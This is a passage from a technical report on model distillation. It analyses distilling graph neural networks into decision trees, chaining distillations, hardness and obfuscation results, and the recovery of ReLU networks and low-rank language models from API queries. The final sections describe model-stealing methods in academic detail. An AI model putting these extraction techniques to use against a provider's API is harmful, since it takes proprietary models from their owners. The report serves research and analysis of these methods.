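The rule in this example is small only if the vertex receives its neighbors' bits directly. In the distillation theorem, the rule can test any vertex's bit and any edge, so it must also determine which vertices are neighbors. Checking whether some vertex has a 1 and an edge to the given vertex then has the same structure as checking two-step reachability, and needs an exponentially large tree for the same reason.

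Giving each vertex its own tree solves the problem in this example. In the first round, each vertex from 2 to n − 1 records a 1 if it has edges to both vertex 1 and vertex n. In the second, vertex n tests whether any of them recorded a 1 or the edge 1–n exists. For 100 vertices, these trees have 690 nodes in total, although the tree for vertex n has depth 99.

### The assumption and the cost

The theorem allows a separate tree for each vertex. A "selector", which tests the vertex's number, joins these trees into a single rule. The source can be any network that computes A^l[T] for some such rule T and satisfies a new version of the linear representation assumption. For each clause b on a path from the root of T, the network must linearly represent A^l[b], which is the output of the full loop when every vertex uses b alone as its rule.

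Under this assumption, Le and Weber state that distillation takes time polynomial in s^n, 2^(nrl), d, m, 1/ε, log(1/δ), τ and B. Here d is the number of bits the rule can test, and the other letters have the same meaning as for decision trees. For six vertices, six rounds and seven-node trees of depth 2, s^n is 117,649 and 2^(nrl) is 2⁷², or about 5 × 10²¹. The algorithm is efficient only if the number of vertices is fixed, the number of rounds is constant and the depth of the trees is at most logarithmic. Le and Weber acknowledge this and don't claim that the algorithm scales to arbitrary graphs.

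Fixing n removes much of the difficulty. A graph with n vertices and one starting bit per vertex has n(n + 1)/2 input bits. Six vertices give 21 bits, or about two million possible inputs, and a distiller could run the source on all of them. For fixed n, the theorem is therefore interesting mainly when the rule can also test extra input bits, which Le and Weber allow.

They conjecture that in a setting this general, the resources needed must grow exponentially with n, and suggest that a single rule shared by all vertices might avoid this. A shared rule could also run on larger graphs, unlike a separate tree for each vertex. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for shortest paths and several other problems, training on a suitable finite set of small graphs is enough to make a graph neural network accurate on graphs of every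 size. The training loss has to include a penalty that limits how sharply the network's output can change with its input.

Instead of using Le and Weber's method, one could unroll the loop into one large decision tree and apply Boix-Adserà's algorithm to it. The tree can compute the bits round by round and reuse them. Each of the n vertices needs at most r tests in each of the l rounds, so the depth need not exceed nrl, and unrolling gives the same factor of 2^(nrl) as their method. Le and Weber estimate that the unrolled tree has depth on the order of r^l, in which case the running time could reach 2^(r^l). With r = 5, l = 6 and six vertices, r^l is 15,625, while nrl is 180.

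The new target class has a clearer advantage in that it requires less of the source network. To distill the unrolled tree, the network needs at least as many neurons as the tree has leaves, which is more than 10¹⁷ for two-step reachability on 100 vertices. Le and Weber's assumption covers only the clauses of the small trees, and six trees of depth 2 have 42 clauses in total.

### Phase 1: probing clauses inside the loop

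Phase 1 still grows clauses one literal at a time, but starts from the n selector clauses. To test a clause b, it runs the loop with b as the rule and checks whether the activations have a low-norm readout of the result. The clauses of the true rule still pass with high probability, and Le and Weber extend the counting lemma to argue that few other clauses pass.

The original lemma needed a stricter error limit. Le and Weber give their limit as 2^(−Θ(kl)) for a clause with k literals, without specifying the constant in the exponent. Their algorithm uses a tolerance of 2^(−(k+1)l−3), not counting the selector's literals. With one round (l = 1), this is 2^(−k−4), which is too loose for the same reason as in the decision-tree case. With two rounds (l = 2), it is 2^(−2k−5), which equals the corrected tolerance.

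With more rounds, the algorithm requires a smaller error than necessary. Le and Weber show that when the rule is a clause with k literals, the loop's output depends on at most k input bits. The Fourier weights of any 0/1 function of k bits are whole multiples of 2^(−k), so if the top term is present, its weight is at least 2^(−k), however many rounds there are. For two literals and six rounds, the algorithm requires an error of about one in two million, although 1/512 would be enough.

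A more serious problem with the lemma is that the top term can be missing. A clause from the tree for vertex 2 includes the condition "this vertex is 2", so when used as a rule it outputs 0 at every other vertex. The algorithm reads its answer at vertex n, where the bit is therefore always 0. A readout with all-zero coefficients matches this exactly, so every clause for vertex 2 passes, whether or not it is in the true tree. The same is true of every vertex except n. If each tree can test 1,000 bits, 1.3 billion three-literal clauses pass for each of these vertices.

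Clauses for vertex n have a similar problem when there are at least two rounds. After the first round, all the other vertices have a 0, so the clause "this vertex is n and vertex 2 has a 1" always gives 0, and "this vertex is n and vertex 2 has a 0" always gives 1. The probes therefore don't show which other vertices' bits the true rule tests.

Phase 1 still keeps every clause of the true trees, but the proof no longer bounds how many other clauses Phase 1 keeps. One repair is to probe each clause on the starting bits and edges, without running the loop, and to assume that the network represents the clauses of all n trees in this form. The corrected lemma for decision trees then applies to each vertex separately.

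### Phase 2: assembling all the trees together

Phase 2 of the decision-tree algorithm scores each clause by its correlation with the source's output. Here that output depends on all n trees, so the distiller can't score the tree for vertex 2 separately from the others.

Le and Weber instead score combinations of n clauses, one from each vertex's tree. In the first round, each input reaches one leaf in every tree. The outputs at these leaves give all n bits after that round, and running the remaining rounds gives the predicted answer. A combination's value is defined like a single clause's, except that all n clauses must be true. A dynamic program then searches for the n trees whose predictions best match these values. If phase 1 leaves c clauses per vertex, there are cⁿ combinations, so n appears in the exponent of the running time.

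This step has two gaps. First, a later round may test an edge that no tree tested in the first round, and then the first-round leaves don't determine the answer. Second, the dynamic program chooses the best subtree below a clause independently of the rest of the tree, which is valid for an ordinary tree because each input ends at one leaf. In a loop, an input can reach one leaf in the first round and a different one in the second, so the best output at the first leaf depends on the output at the second. The proof therefore doesn't establish the stated running time for two or more rounds.

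The obstacle is the size of the search, not the number of samples. Suppose there are six vertices, each with a tree of depth 2 whose internal nodes each test one of 12 bits. There are at most 12³ × 2⁴ = 27,648 such trees per vertex, so there are about 4 × 10²⁶ combinations to search. By the counting argument for finite classes, about 6,400 samples are enough to make it unlikely that any combination with more than 1% error matches the source on all of them.

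### Experiments on six vertices

Le and Weber tested the method on graphs with six vertices and six rounds. For each depth from 2 to 5, they drew a random tree for every vertex and trained a five-layer ResNet, with no built-in graph structure, to compute the resulting algorithm. They then fitted readouts for the clauses of the true trees and ran a simplified version of the distillation algorithm, which kept the 10, 50, 100 or 200 best clauses of each length. The ranges in the table cover these four settings.

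| Depth | Source accuracy | Distilled accuracy | Share of clauses probed | Average readout error, no norm limit | Average readout error, norm at most 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.74–0.76 | 21–100% | 0.21 | 1.94 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.90–0.91 | 5–42% | 0.33 | 1.27 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.63–0.68 | 1–14% | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.66–0.69 | 0.4–6% | 0.06 | 0.22 |

For ordinary trees, keeping more clauses brought Boix-Adserà's extracted trees to almost perfect accuracy, but here it made little difference. The largest setting at depth 2 probed all 1,734 possible clauses, and the distilled model was still right on only 76% of inputs.

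The simplified second phase is a likely cause. A full table of values would have had about 6 × 10¹⁴ entries at depth 2, so Le and Weber estimated agreement with the source from random inputs instead. They first discarded the clauses with the highest readout errors, leaving about 200 of 289 per vertex. The dynamic program then returned two candidate trees for each vertex, so the final search compared only 64 combinations. At depth 3 it returned one tree per vertex, so there was nothing to compare. If the true trees were not among these candidates, more probing could not have recovered them.

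The readout errors don't support the assumption either. A readout that always gives ½ has a squared error of 0.25 on any 0/1 function, which is lower than the average of 0.33 at depth 3. Under the norm limit, the average error is 1.94, yet a readout that always gives 0 satisfies any norm limit and has a squared error of at most 1. The fitting procedure, which ran for only 100 steps in the unrestricted case, therefore failed to find even that readout, so we can't infer from its error whether a good one exists.

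The accuracies are also hard to judge without knowing how often the source gives its more common answer. If it outputs 1 on 90% of inputs at depth 3, always answering 1 would be as accurate as the distilled model. At depths 4 and 5, the source had not fully learned the algorithm, so the theorem doesn't apply.

### Sources that already pass messages

The joint search is necessary because the distiller isn't given the bit each vertex should have after each round. If the source is itself a graph neural network with a few discrete states per vertex, the distiller can record those states. *DT+GNN* (Müller, Martinkus and colleagues, 2022) trains such a network with ten possible states, then replaces each of its update functions with a decision tree fitted to the function's recorded inputs and outputs. The trees can test how many neighbors are in a given state, or whether more are in one state than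 another. The resulting models were about as accurate as conventional graph neural networks. On a data set of proteins, the final tree used only the counts of certain chemical structures, not how they were connected.

Distilling each update separately turns one hard search into several ordinary tree-learning problems, but small errors can add up. If the learned trees disagree with the source on an average fraction ε of the updates in a run with n vertices and l rounds, the whole run matches the source with probability at least 1 − nlε. With six vertices and six rounds, there are 36 updates, so this bound guarantees a total error below 1% only if the trees are wrong on less than about 0.03% of updates on average.

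A graph neural network may also have learned a different algorithm from the one the distiller expects. He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, traced which connections a trained network used to compute shortest paths. They found a circuit of 10 parameters, out of 18,240 connections, that carries out Bellman-Ford. When they trained a network on shortest paths and breadth-first search together, it derived the breadth-first search answer from the shortest-path distance. A distiller that looked for the steps of breadth-first search in this network might not find them, even though the network gave the right answers.

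## Chaining distillations, and conversions that stay hard with full access

A distiller can convert a model in several steps. For example, it can turn a network that computes a junta into a table, then write the table as a decision tree. If every step is efficient and nearly exact, so is the whole chain. Boix-Adserà uses this to rank model classes by which can be converted into which.

### Errors add up

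Suppose one algorithm distills a source model f into a middle model g with error at most ε₁, and another distills g into a final model h with error at most ε₂. Wherever h disagrees with f, either g disagrees with f or h disagrees with g, so the error of h relative to f is at most ε₁ + ε₂. The failure probabilities and running times also add.

Boix-Adserà states that the chain needs only as many samples as its more demanding step, which means using the same samples for both steps. The proof doesn't justify this reuse, because the second algorithm's guarantee is for a model chosen before the samples are drawn. The intermediate model g depends on the first step's samples, which could therefore be misleading about it. The argument works if the second step draws fresh samples, so the safe number is the sum of the two steps' requirements.

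Long chains use more samples than necessary. If a chain of ten perfect distillations on countable inputs is allowed a total error of 1% and a total failure probability of 5%, an equal split allows each step an error of 0.1% and a failure probability of 0.5%. Each step then needs 5,299 samples, or about 53,000 in total. But the chain implies that the last class can match every source model, so a direct distiller needs only 300. Chaining can still help by making the computation feasible.

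This works only if the number of steps is fixed. Each step's running time depends on the size of the model it receives, and if every step squares that size, ten steps raise it to the power 1,024.

### Ranking classes by convertibility

A class F can be distilled into G in polynomial time if some algorithm does it with time and samples polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the source model. Because conversions chain, this relation orders model classes, with ties when two classes convert into each other. Boix-Adserà starts with three links:

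- Networks that compute k-juntas convert into explicit k-juntas, using queries.
- k-juntas convert into trees of depth k.
- Networks that satisfy the linear representation assumption for a tree convert into explicit trees.

The third link needs a restriction that the paper's diagram omits. For arbitrary distributions, the extraction algorithm takes time polynomial in 2^r, where r is the depth of the tree, but the paper's measure of network size doesn't include 2^r. The link therefore holds only for uniform inputs, or for trees whose depth is at most logarithmic in their size.

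Chaining the first two links turns the four-bit network into a table with eight rows and then into a tree with 15 nodes, although the smallest tree has seven. The distiller can instead use dynamic programming to find the smallest tree for the table. That takes time polynomial in 3^k, and so also in the table's 2^k rows.

Boix-Adserà proposes that if F converts efficiently into G, we should consider F at least as interpretable as G, because anyone with a model from F can convert it and read the result. General circuits then rank last in interpretability, since every model that a computer can run efficiently converts into a circuit.

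Under this proposal, networks that compute juntas are exactly as interpretable as juntas, because a table is also easy to write as a network with one neuron per row. Yet nobody can read the rule from the network's weights. The order measures what a reader could find out with a computer and the right algorithm, not what a person can see.

The order also ignores polynomial differences in size, so it treats a tree with a thousand nodes as no more readable than a converted tree with a million. It ranks juntas strictly above trees because trees don't convert efficiently into juntas, but a tree can be easier to read. For example, the AND of 100 bits has a tree with 201 nodes that anyone can summarize as "all the bits are 1". Suppose half of the inputs are all ones and the other half have a single 0 in a random position. A junta that reads only k of the bits can't detect a 0 among the others, so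 its error is at least (100 − k)/200. Getting this down to 1% takes 98 bits and a table with about 3 × 10²⁹ rows.

Many pairs of classes are incomparable, meaning that neither ranks above the other. Boix-Adserà acknowledges that users may still find one of two incomparable classes more interpretable, and asks which common classes are incomparable. Linear classifiers and small decision trees are one example. A small tree can compute the parity of two bits, which every linear classifier gets wrong on at least one of the four inputs. A majority vote is a linear classifier, but any tree that computes it exactly is exponentially large. Trees with 1% error are also exponentially large if half of the inputs have a majority of one vote and the other half are made by flipping one of the winning votes in such inputs.

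### Agnostic steps don't chain

The best match to an imperfect copy may be a poor match to the original. Suppose there are three equally likely inputs and the source outputs 0 on all of them, which we write as 000. The middle class contains only 100, and the final class contains 010 and 110.

| Model | Error relative to the source, 000 | Error relative to the middle model, 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1/3 | 0 |
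| 010 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 110 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The first step has to output 100. The second step correctly picks 110 as the closest match to 100, so the chain ends with an error of 2/3, although 010 has an error of only 1/3. More samples wouldn't reduce this error.

We can bound the damage by how far the middle model is from the source. Write error(a, b) for the probability that a and b disagree, and let h* be the final model closest to f. If the second step is agnostic, with accuracy ε₂, then:

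error(h, f) ≤ error(h, g) + error(g, f)

≤ error(h*, g) + ε₂ + error(g, f)

≤ error(h*, f) + 2·error(g, f) + ε₂

If the first step is an ordinary distillation with error at most ε₁, the result is within 2ε₁ + ε₂ of the best final model, so the chain is a valid agnostic distillation. The same calculation applies to Urner and colleagues' two-stage method, where the first step learns a model instead of distilling one.

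The factor of 2 can't be removed. Suppose there are four equally likely inputs, and we write each model as its four outputs. The source is 0000, the middle model is 1000, and the final class contains 0000 and 1100. Both models in the final class differ from the middle model on one input, so the second step may output 1100. That model differs from the source on 50% of inputs, twice the middle model's 25%, even though the final class contains the source.

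The exact step also has to come first. If the source is 000, the middle class contains only 100, and the final class contains both 100 and 000, the second step can copy the middle model perfectly and still produce 100 instead of 000.

Compressing a large network before extracting a tree from it can make the tree worse. If the compressed network disagrees with the original on 5% of inputs, even a perfect extraction can produce a tree ten percentage points worse than the best tree for the original.

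### Enough information, too much computation

The distiller may be unable to write down an exact match in reasonable time, even when one exists and finding it takes no samples.

For example, let N be the product of two different primes. The source model is stored as N. Given a whole number z and a position i, it outputs the i-th bit of z² mod N. A target model stores two different primes instead of N and does the same calculation with their product. The two classes compute the same functions, so distillation needs no samples.

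But an accurate output would reveal the factors of N. Take N = 77 and z = 9, the first whole number above √77. Dividing z² = 81 by 77 leaves a remainder of 4. If the distiller returns two primes whose product M also gives the remainder 4, then M divides 81 − 4 = 77. The only product of two primes that divides 77 is 77 itself, so the two primes must be 7 and 11.

The same argument works for larger N. Suppose every sample from D uses the first whole number above √N and one of the n bit positions, chosen at random. A target model with error below 1/n gets the whole remainder right, so it contains the factors of N. Anyone who knows N can generate samples from D, so a polynomial-time distiller would give a polynomial-time factoring algorithm. If factoring is hard, which nobody has proved, no such distiller exists.

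The reverse conversion only takes a multiplication, so the pairs of primes rank strictly above the moduli in the order. This seems right, since the primes make other problems easy, such as finding square roots modulo N.

The difficulty here does not come from hidden weights, because the distiller sees all of N. A query learner could also find N by reading the bits of z² mod N for several values of z, subtracting each remainder from z², and taking the greatest common divisor of the results.

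This example is artificial, and Boix-Adserà asks whether there are natural cases where distillation is statistically possible but computationally hard. The NP-hard problem of finding small trees is closer to a natural case, but the hardness proof uses functions built from graphs, and training might never produce such functions.

A classical result described in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives another example. It concerns networks of three threshold neurons in two layers, where each neuron outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs is large enough. Deciding whether such a network can fit a given set of labeled examples is NP-hard. To turn this into a distillation problem, let the source be a lookup table of m labeled examples, and let D pick one of them at random. An agnostic distiller whose error is less than 1/m above that of the best three-neuron network finds a perfect fit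 whenever there is one, so the problem stays hard even when the distiller can read the whole table.

In all of these cases, the difficulty comes from the required form of the output. If the target class allowed any program, the distiller could return the source model. Learning from examples, by contrast, can be hard even when the learner may output any program, as in the results based on learning with errors.

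Access to code doesn't always remove that difficulty. The October 2026 survey *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* covers "white-box learning", in which the learner receives the program that generates the labeled examples. Suppose this program uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from random bits. For each example, the program draws a new seed and uses the first few bits of the resulting string as the input and the next bit as the label. The learner can read the code and generate any number of examples, but an efficient learner that predicted the labels noticeably better than chance could be used to tell the generator's strings from random bits.

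The survey proves that an efficient white-box learner can compete with the best possible predictor exactly when auxiliary-input one-way functions don't exist. These are families of functions that are easy to compute, but no single efficient algorithm can invert every one of them. A distiller has an advantage over a white-box learner because the program it is given computes the label from the input, instead of generating the two together.

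### Obfuscation and the value of the weights

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is unintelligible. Ideally, the result is a "virtual black box", meaning that an efficient algorithm can work out from the code only what it could also work out from queries. If every network could be obfuscated this way, access to the weights would have no guaranteed advantage over queries.

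Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, proved that no obfuscator can rewrite every program so that having its code is no more useful than being able to query it. Assuming one-way functions exist, they construct functions whose original source code an efficient algorithm can recover from *any* efficient program that computes them, but which no efficient algorithm can recover from queries alone, except with negligible probability.

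The construction runs one program on another. It uses two secret 100-bit strings, α and β. Program C outputs β when given α, and zeros otherwise. Program T takes another program as input, runs it on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β. A billion queries have less than one chance in 10²⁰ of hitting α, so to a query learner C looks like a program that always outputs zeros. But someone with any working code for C can give that code to T, which then outputs 1.

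For circuits, this needs a further step, because a circuit has a fixed input length and the code for C may be too long for T. Barak and colleagues replace T with a circuit that supplies the bits of α in encrypted form and can perform logical operations on encrypted bits. Someone with the code for C can then run it on the encrypted α, one gate at a time, to get an encrypted β. Given this encrypted β, the circuit outputs α. A final component outputs the rest of the source code when its input is α.

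In this distillation problem, the source class contains every efficient program for these functions, and the target class contains the original source code. A distiller with full access needs polynomial time and no samples, while no efficient query learner succeeds. Valiant's encryption example also separated full access from query access, but there the description contained the key in plain form, whereas here the separation holds however the program is written.

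Barak and colleagues extend the result to neural networks with a fixed number of layers of threshold neurons (constant-depth threshold circuits), under assumptions such as the hardness of factoring. But training is unlikely to produce a network that the result covers. Random examples of C would all have output zero, so a network trained on them could reach almost perfect accuracy without storing α or β. The paper also extends the result to approximate copies, but only if they are random programs that are very likely to be right on each individual input, including α.

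Obfuscation is easy at the other extreme, where a query learner can efficiently learn the function exactly. The obfuscator can run the query learner on the program and publish the learner's output, which depends only on the program's answers. For a network that computes a junta of five bits, the obfuscator would publish a table with 32 rows. Access to the original weights could at most save some computation.

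Small decision trees are a less obvious case. Efficient query learners can already build a formula that closely matches any small tree. Any distillation method that works on every program close to a small tree would also work on this formula, so the method wouldn't need the original weights. To gain anything from the weights, a method has to use the way a particular network stores the tree, which is what the linear representation assumption describes.

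The source class is important here because the distiller uses it to decide what to look for. In *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?*, Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues (2017) study algorithms that must answer a question correctly for every circuit, such as whether the circuit ever outputs 1. Their "Black-Box Hypothesis", which Barak and colleagues had proposed under another name, is that if such a question is easy to answer from the circuit's code, it is also easy to answer from queries and a bound on the circuit's size. Proving the hypothesis would prove P ≠ NP, because checking whether a circuit with n input bits ever outputs 1 can take about 2^n queries.

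Disproving the hypothesis also looks hard. Impagliazzo and colleagues show that some kinds of counterexample would lead to fast methods for deciding whether a circuit ever outputs 1. These include any counterexample that depends only on how many inputs make the circuit output 1. The functions that can't be obfuscated don't disprove the hypothesis, because the algorithm that reads their code only has to work on programs from one special family. A distiller also knows which family its source comes from, so weight access could still be valuable even if the hypothesis is true.

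### Hiding a small tree

Weaker forms of obfuscation remain possible. One is indistinguishability obfuscation, which requires that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two circuits that have the same size and compute the same function. In *One-Way Functions and (Im)perfect Obfuscation*, Komargodski, Moran and colleagues credit this definition to the 2001 version of Barak and colleagues' paper. *Endogenous Interpretation* (2026) describes "best-possible" obfuscation, whose output reveals no more than any equivalent program does.

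If efficient indistinguishability obfuscators exist, they can hide a function's small decision tree from any efficient algorithm, even one given the complete code for the function. The proof that finding small trees is NP-hard uses functions built from graphs. One circuit for such a function follows the small tree, and another uses only the graph's list of edges. If both circuits are padded to the same size and obfuscated, no efficient algorithm can tell them apart. An efficient algorithm that recovered the small tree from the first obfuscated circuit would therefore also recover it from the second. But anyone can build the second circuit from the graph, so this algorithm would give an efficient solution to an NP-hard problem.

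Ordinary scrambling is much weaker. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) applied a lightweight scrambling method to the language model GPT-2 small and compared the model before and after, replacing activations in different parts of the model to find which parts affected its output. The main circuit, which carries information about a repeated name to the end of the sentence, survived, but its activity was more diffuse and its importance was spread over more of the model.

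Scrambling that only reorders or rotates the activations would not interfere with the tree-extraction algorithm, because applying the same transformation to a readout's coefficients gives the same output with the same norm.

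## Recovering networks and language models from queries alone

Scrambling a model's weights matters only if outsiders can see them. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface that takes inputs and returns outputs. Outsiders can still try to copy the model by querying the API, which security researchers call model extraction or model stealing. In this report's terms, it is distillation with query access.

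A learner that can only query the source model can't simply return it, so it has to rebuild the model even when the source and target classes are the same. Efficient query algorithms can do this for juntas, and nearly do it for small decision trees on uniform inputs, using one-bit answers. A neural network with real-valued output gives much more information per query, and the way its output changes with the input can reveal individual hidden units.

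### How kinks reveal hidden units

A ReLU network with one hidden layer is a sum of terms ±ReLU(weighted sum of the inputs − threshold), one for each hidden unit, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. As the input moves along a line, the output has a constant slope until a unit switches on or off, which changes the slope and makes a kink.

Suppose the hidden network is

F(x1, x2) = ReLU(2x1 + x2 − 2) − ReLU(x1 − 3x2 − 3)

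and the learner keeps x2 at 0 while increasing x1. The output stays at 0 until x1 = 1, rises with slope 2 until x1 = 3, and then rises with slope 1. Away from the kinks the network is locally a linear function of both inputs plus a constant, and three queries at nearby points determine it:

| Part of the line | Function computed nearby |
|---|---|
| x1 below 1 | 0 |
| x1 between 1 and 3 | 2x1 + x2 − 2 |
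| x1 above 3 | x1 + 4x2 + 1 |

Subtracting each row from the next gives the unit that switched on between them. The differences are 2x1 + x2 − 2 and −(x1 − 3x2 − 3), which are the two units with their signs. Nine queries are enough, plus a few more to find a point in each range.

The location and size of a kink don't determine which side of it the unit is active on, because ReLU(u) and ReLU(−u) bend at the same place and by the same amount. They differ only by the linear function u. Some earlier methods tried every combination of sides, which takes 2^k attempts for k units. The algorithm in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) instead picks either side for each unit and corrects the result with a linear term, which two more units can compute because u = ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u).

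The algorithm exactly recovers almost every network with one hidden layer. For d inputs and k units, it needs on the order of kd + k·log(1/ρ) queries, where ρ measures how far the network is from degenerate cases, such as two kinks that nearly coincide. With 100 inputs and 50 units, kd is 5,000 and the network has 5,100 parameters. Apart from constants and the logarithmic term, the learner therefore makes about one query per parameter, which is possible only because each answer is an exact real number.

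Daniely and Granot also recover many networks with two hidden layers (the "three layers" of the title include the output). Each first-layer unit switches on across a flat boundary, while a second-layer unit's boundary bends wherever it crosses one of those flat boundaries. The algorithm uses this difference to identify and recover the first layer, then treats the rest as a network with one hidden layer whose inputs are the first layer's outputs. To query that smaller network freely, the learner must be able to produce any combination of first-layer outputs, so the first layer can't have more units than there are inputs. Every first-layer output must also always affect the final output, which is true of most networks if the second layer has at least 3.5 times as many units as the first.

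### Kinks too close together to find

Some networks have kinks that no efficient learner can locate. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, give this example with one input and three units:

ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − a − w) − ReLU(2x − 2a − w)

A network's output can be 0 everywhere except between a and a + w, where it forms a triangular bump of height w/2. A binary search compares slopes at the ends and the middle of an interval to decide which half contains a kink. Here all three slopes are 0 unless one of the points lies in the bump, so the search can't tell which half to choose. Finding the bump takes on the order of 1/w queries, and w can be arbitrarily small, so no fixed number of queries is enough to recover every network exactly.

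A learner who accepts a small error can ignore most such bumps. If x has a standard normal distribution, missing a bump of width 0.1 adds less than 0.00004 to the mean squared error. Scaling up the weights would make the error from missing a narrow bump significant again, so the running time has to depend on how large the weights can be.

Chen, Klivans and Meka prove that kinks are close together on a random line only when the network contains a cluster of similar units, and that a much smaller network can approximate the whole cluster. Their algorithm divides the line into short intervals and measures the network's gradient in each. It gets candidate units from the differences between these gradients, then uses linear regression to find a combination that matches the network. For Gaussian inputs, the number of queries and the running time are polynomial in the number of inputs and units,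 the size of the weights and thresholds, 1/ε and log(1/δ).

The bump also shows that the number of queries can't grow only logarithmically with 1/ε, though it does for some simpler classes. A halfspace has only one boundary, so binary search works even though each answer is only yes or no. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) reports that this takes about d·log(1/ε) queries. With d = 100 inputs and an error of ε = 0.1%, that is roughly 1,000 queries, while learning from random examples takes about 100,000 examples.

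### Where queries stop helping

Learning the same networks from random examples is probably much harder. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can do it for one hidden layer if the outputs contain a little Gaussian noise, assuming that a continuous version of learning with errors is hard. (The query algorithms above assume exact answers, so the comparison isn't perfectly even.)

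Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) prove in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* that networks with two hidden layers are hard to learn from random examples even without noise, assuming that learning with rounding is hard. That problem is like learning with errors, but with rounding in place of random errors.

The same paper shows that queries aren't enough to learn ReLU networks efficiently beyond some fixed number of layers, assuming that learning with errors or decisional Diffie-Hellman, both standard cryptographic problems, is hard. Under that assumption, no polynomial-time query algorithm can learn every network of that depth, even to within a small constant squared error on Gaussian inputs.

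The proof starts from a pseudorandom function, a function with a secret key whose outputs no efficient query learner can tell from random ones. Valiant's encryption example used the same idea for inputs made of bits. Real-valued inputs create a new problem for the proof, because a learner could query points between the bit values and look for kinks. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues remove this opportunity with a network that computes

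ReLU( f(z rounded to bits) − penalty(z) ),

where f is the pseudorandom function. A ReLU network can't round perfectly, since its output has no jumps. The penalty is large wherever the rounding is inaccurate, so the network outputs 0 there. The penalty doesn't depend on the key. Anyone who could query f on bits could therefore work out the network's answer at any real-valued point from a single query, and learning the network would break the pseudorandom function.

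This leaves a gap between the shallow networks that query algorithms can learn and the deeper ones they can't. In 2022 nobody knew at what depth the change occurs. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues connect this to the long-standing question of how shallow a circuit can be and still compute a pseudorandom function. Like the result on obfuscation, the theorem is about worst-case networks that training may never produce.

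### What each answer is worth

A classifier or language model usually computes a probability for every possible answer. An API may return all of these probabilities, only the one for the answer it drew, or none. In *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains*, Zhao and Zhu (2023) measure how much the difference matters.

In their setting there are S possible inputs and A possible labels, and the source, or teacher, can have any label probabilities for each input. The student sees n random inputs, each with one label drawn at random by the teacher, and may output any table of probabilities. The error is the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between the teacher's and student's label probabilities), averaged over inputs. The last two columns show how many samples the rates imply for 1% error with 100 inputs, ignoring constants and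 logarithms. A language model's vocabulary has on the order of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

| The teacher reveals | Worst-case error | Samples, 25 labels | Samples, 100,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| only the drawn label | √(SA/n) | 25 million | 100 billion |
| the drawn label and its probability | SA/n | 250,000 | 1 billion |
| all label probabilities | S/n | 10,000 | 10,000 |

If the teacher returns only labels, the student has to estimate each label's probability from how often it appears, and the error shrinks only as 1/√n. If the teacher also returns the drawn label's probability, the student knows that probability exactly after one appearance, and the only errors come from labels that haven't appeared yet. If the teacher returns all the probabilities, the student needs to see each input only once. A student who could also choose the inputs would then need only 100 queries,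 one for each input.

Training on the teacher's reported probabilities can also bias the student. One natural method trains on the drawn labels with cross-entropy loss and weights each label by the probability the teacher reports for it. This overweights likely labels, because they are drawn more often and also get more weight each time. If the teacher's probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the student converges to their normalized squares, about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and more data doesn't fix this. Zhao and Zhu show that matching the reported log-probabilities with a squared loss avoids this bias and achieves the SA/n rate.

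Seeing probabilities gives no advantage when the teacher always gives the same label to the same input, as the Boolean functions in the earlier sections do. A single label then fully determines the teacher's output distribution on that input, so labels alone achieve the S/n rate.

A teacher can also answer consistently but make errors that look random. *Knowledge Distillation: Bad Models Can Be Good Role Models* (Kaplun, Malach and colleagues, 2022) studies networks that fit noisy training labels and reproduce the noise on new inputs. Suppose such a network gives the wrong yes/no answer on 30% of inputs, in a pattern the student's class can't express. The student can't copy the individual mistakes, so it does best by giving the most common answer among similar inputs. The majority answer among 100 similar inputs is wrong with probability below 0.04%.

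Kaplun and colleagues prove that distilling from such "samplers" gives a student close to the best possible classifier. The student agrees with its teacher on only about 70% of inputs, so this is agnostic distillation in which the student is more accurate than the teacher. Repeating a single query wouldn't have the same effect, because the teacher would repeat the same mistake.

### Low-rank language models

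Storing a table of probabilities for whole texts is infeasible because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. Efficient learning therefore requires structure that different texts share. Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, describe this structure using matrix rank. For each length t, they define a matrix with a column for every history h of t tokens, a row for every possible continuation f, and entries Pr[f | h]. A model has rank S if each of these matrices has rank at most S.

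For example, suppose a program picks one of two coins at random and tosses it 100 times. One coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.2. The tosses so far help predict later ones only by changing how likely it is that each coin was picked, so every column is a mixture of the same two columns, one for each coin, and the rank is 2. More generally, a hidden Markov model, which moves at random among S hidden states and emits a token at each step, has rank at most S.

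Liu and Moitra's algorithm uses conditional queries, in which it chooses a history and receives one random continuation. It learns any model of rank S to within total variation distance η, and its query count and running time are polynomial in S, the number of tokens, the length of the text and 1/η.

At each length, the algorithm looks for a few histories whose continuation probabilities give those of all the others as weighted sums. In the coin example, HH and TT are enough at length two. The probability of any continuation after HT is 0.37 times its probability after HH plus 0.63 times its probability after TT. At most S histories are needed per length, with coefficients between −1 and 1.

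To generate text, the copy tracks only the current coefficients. It computes the next token's probabilities from them, draws a token, and rewrites the result in terms of the chosen histories of the next length. For 100 tosses, the rewriting rules take about 800 coefficients, although there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences.

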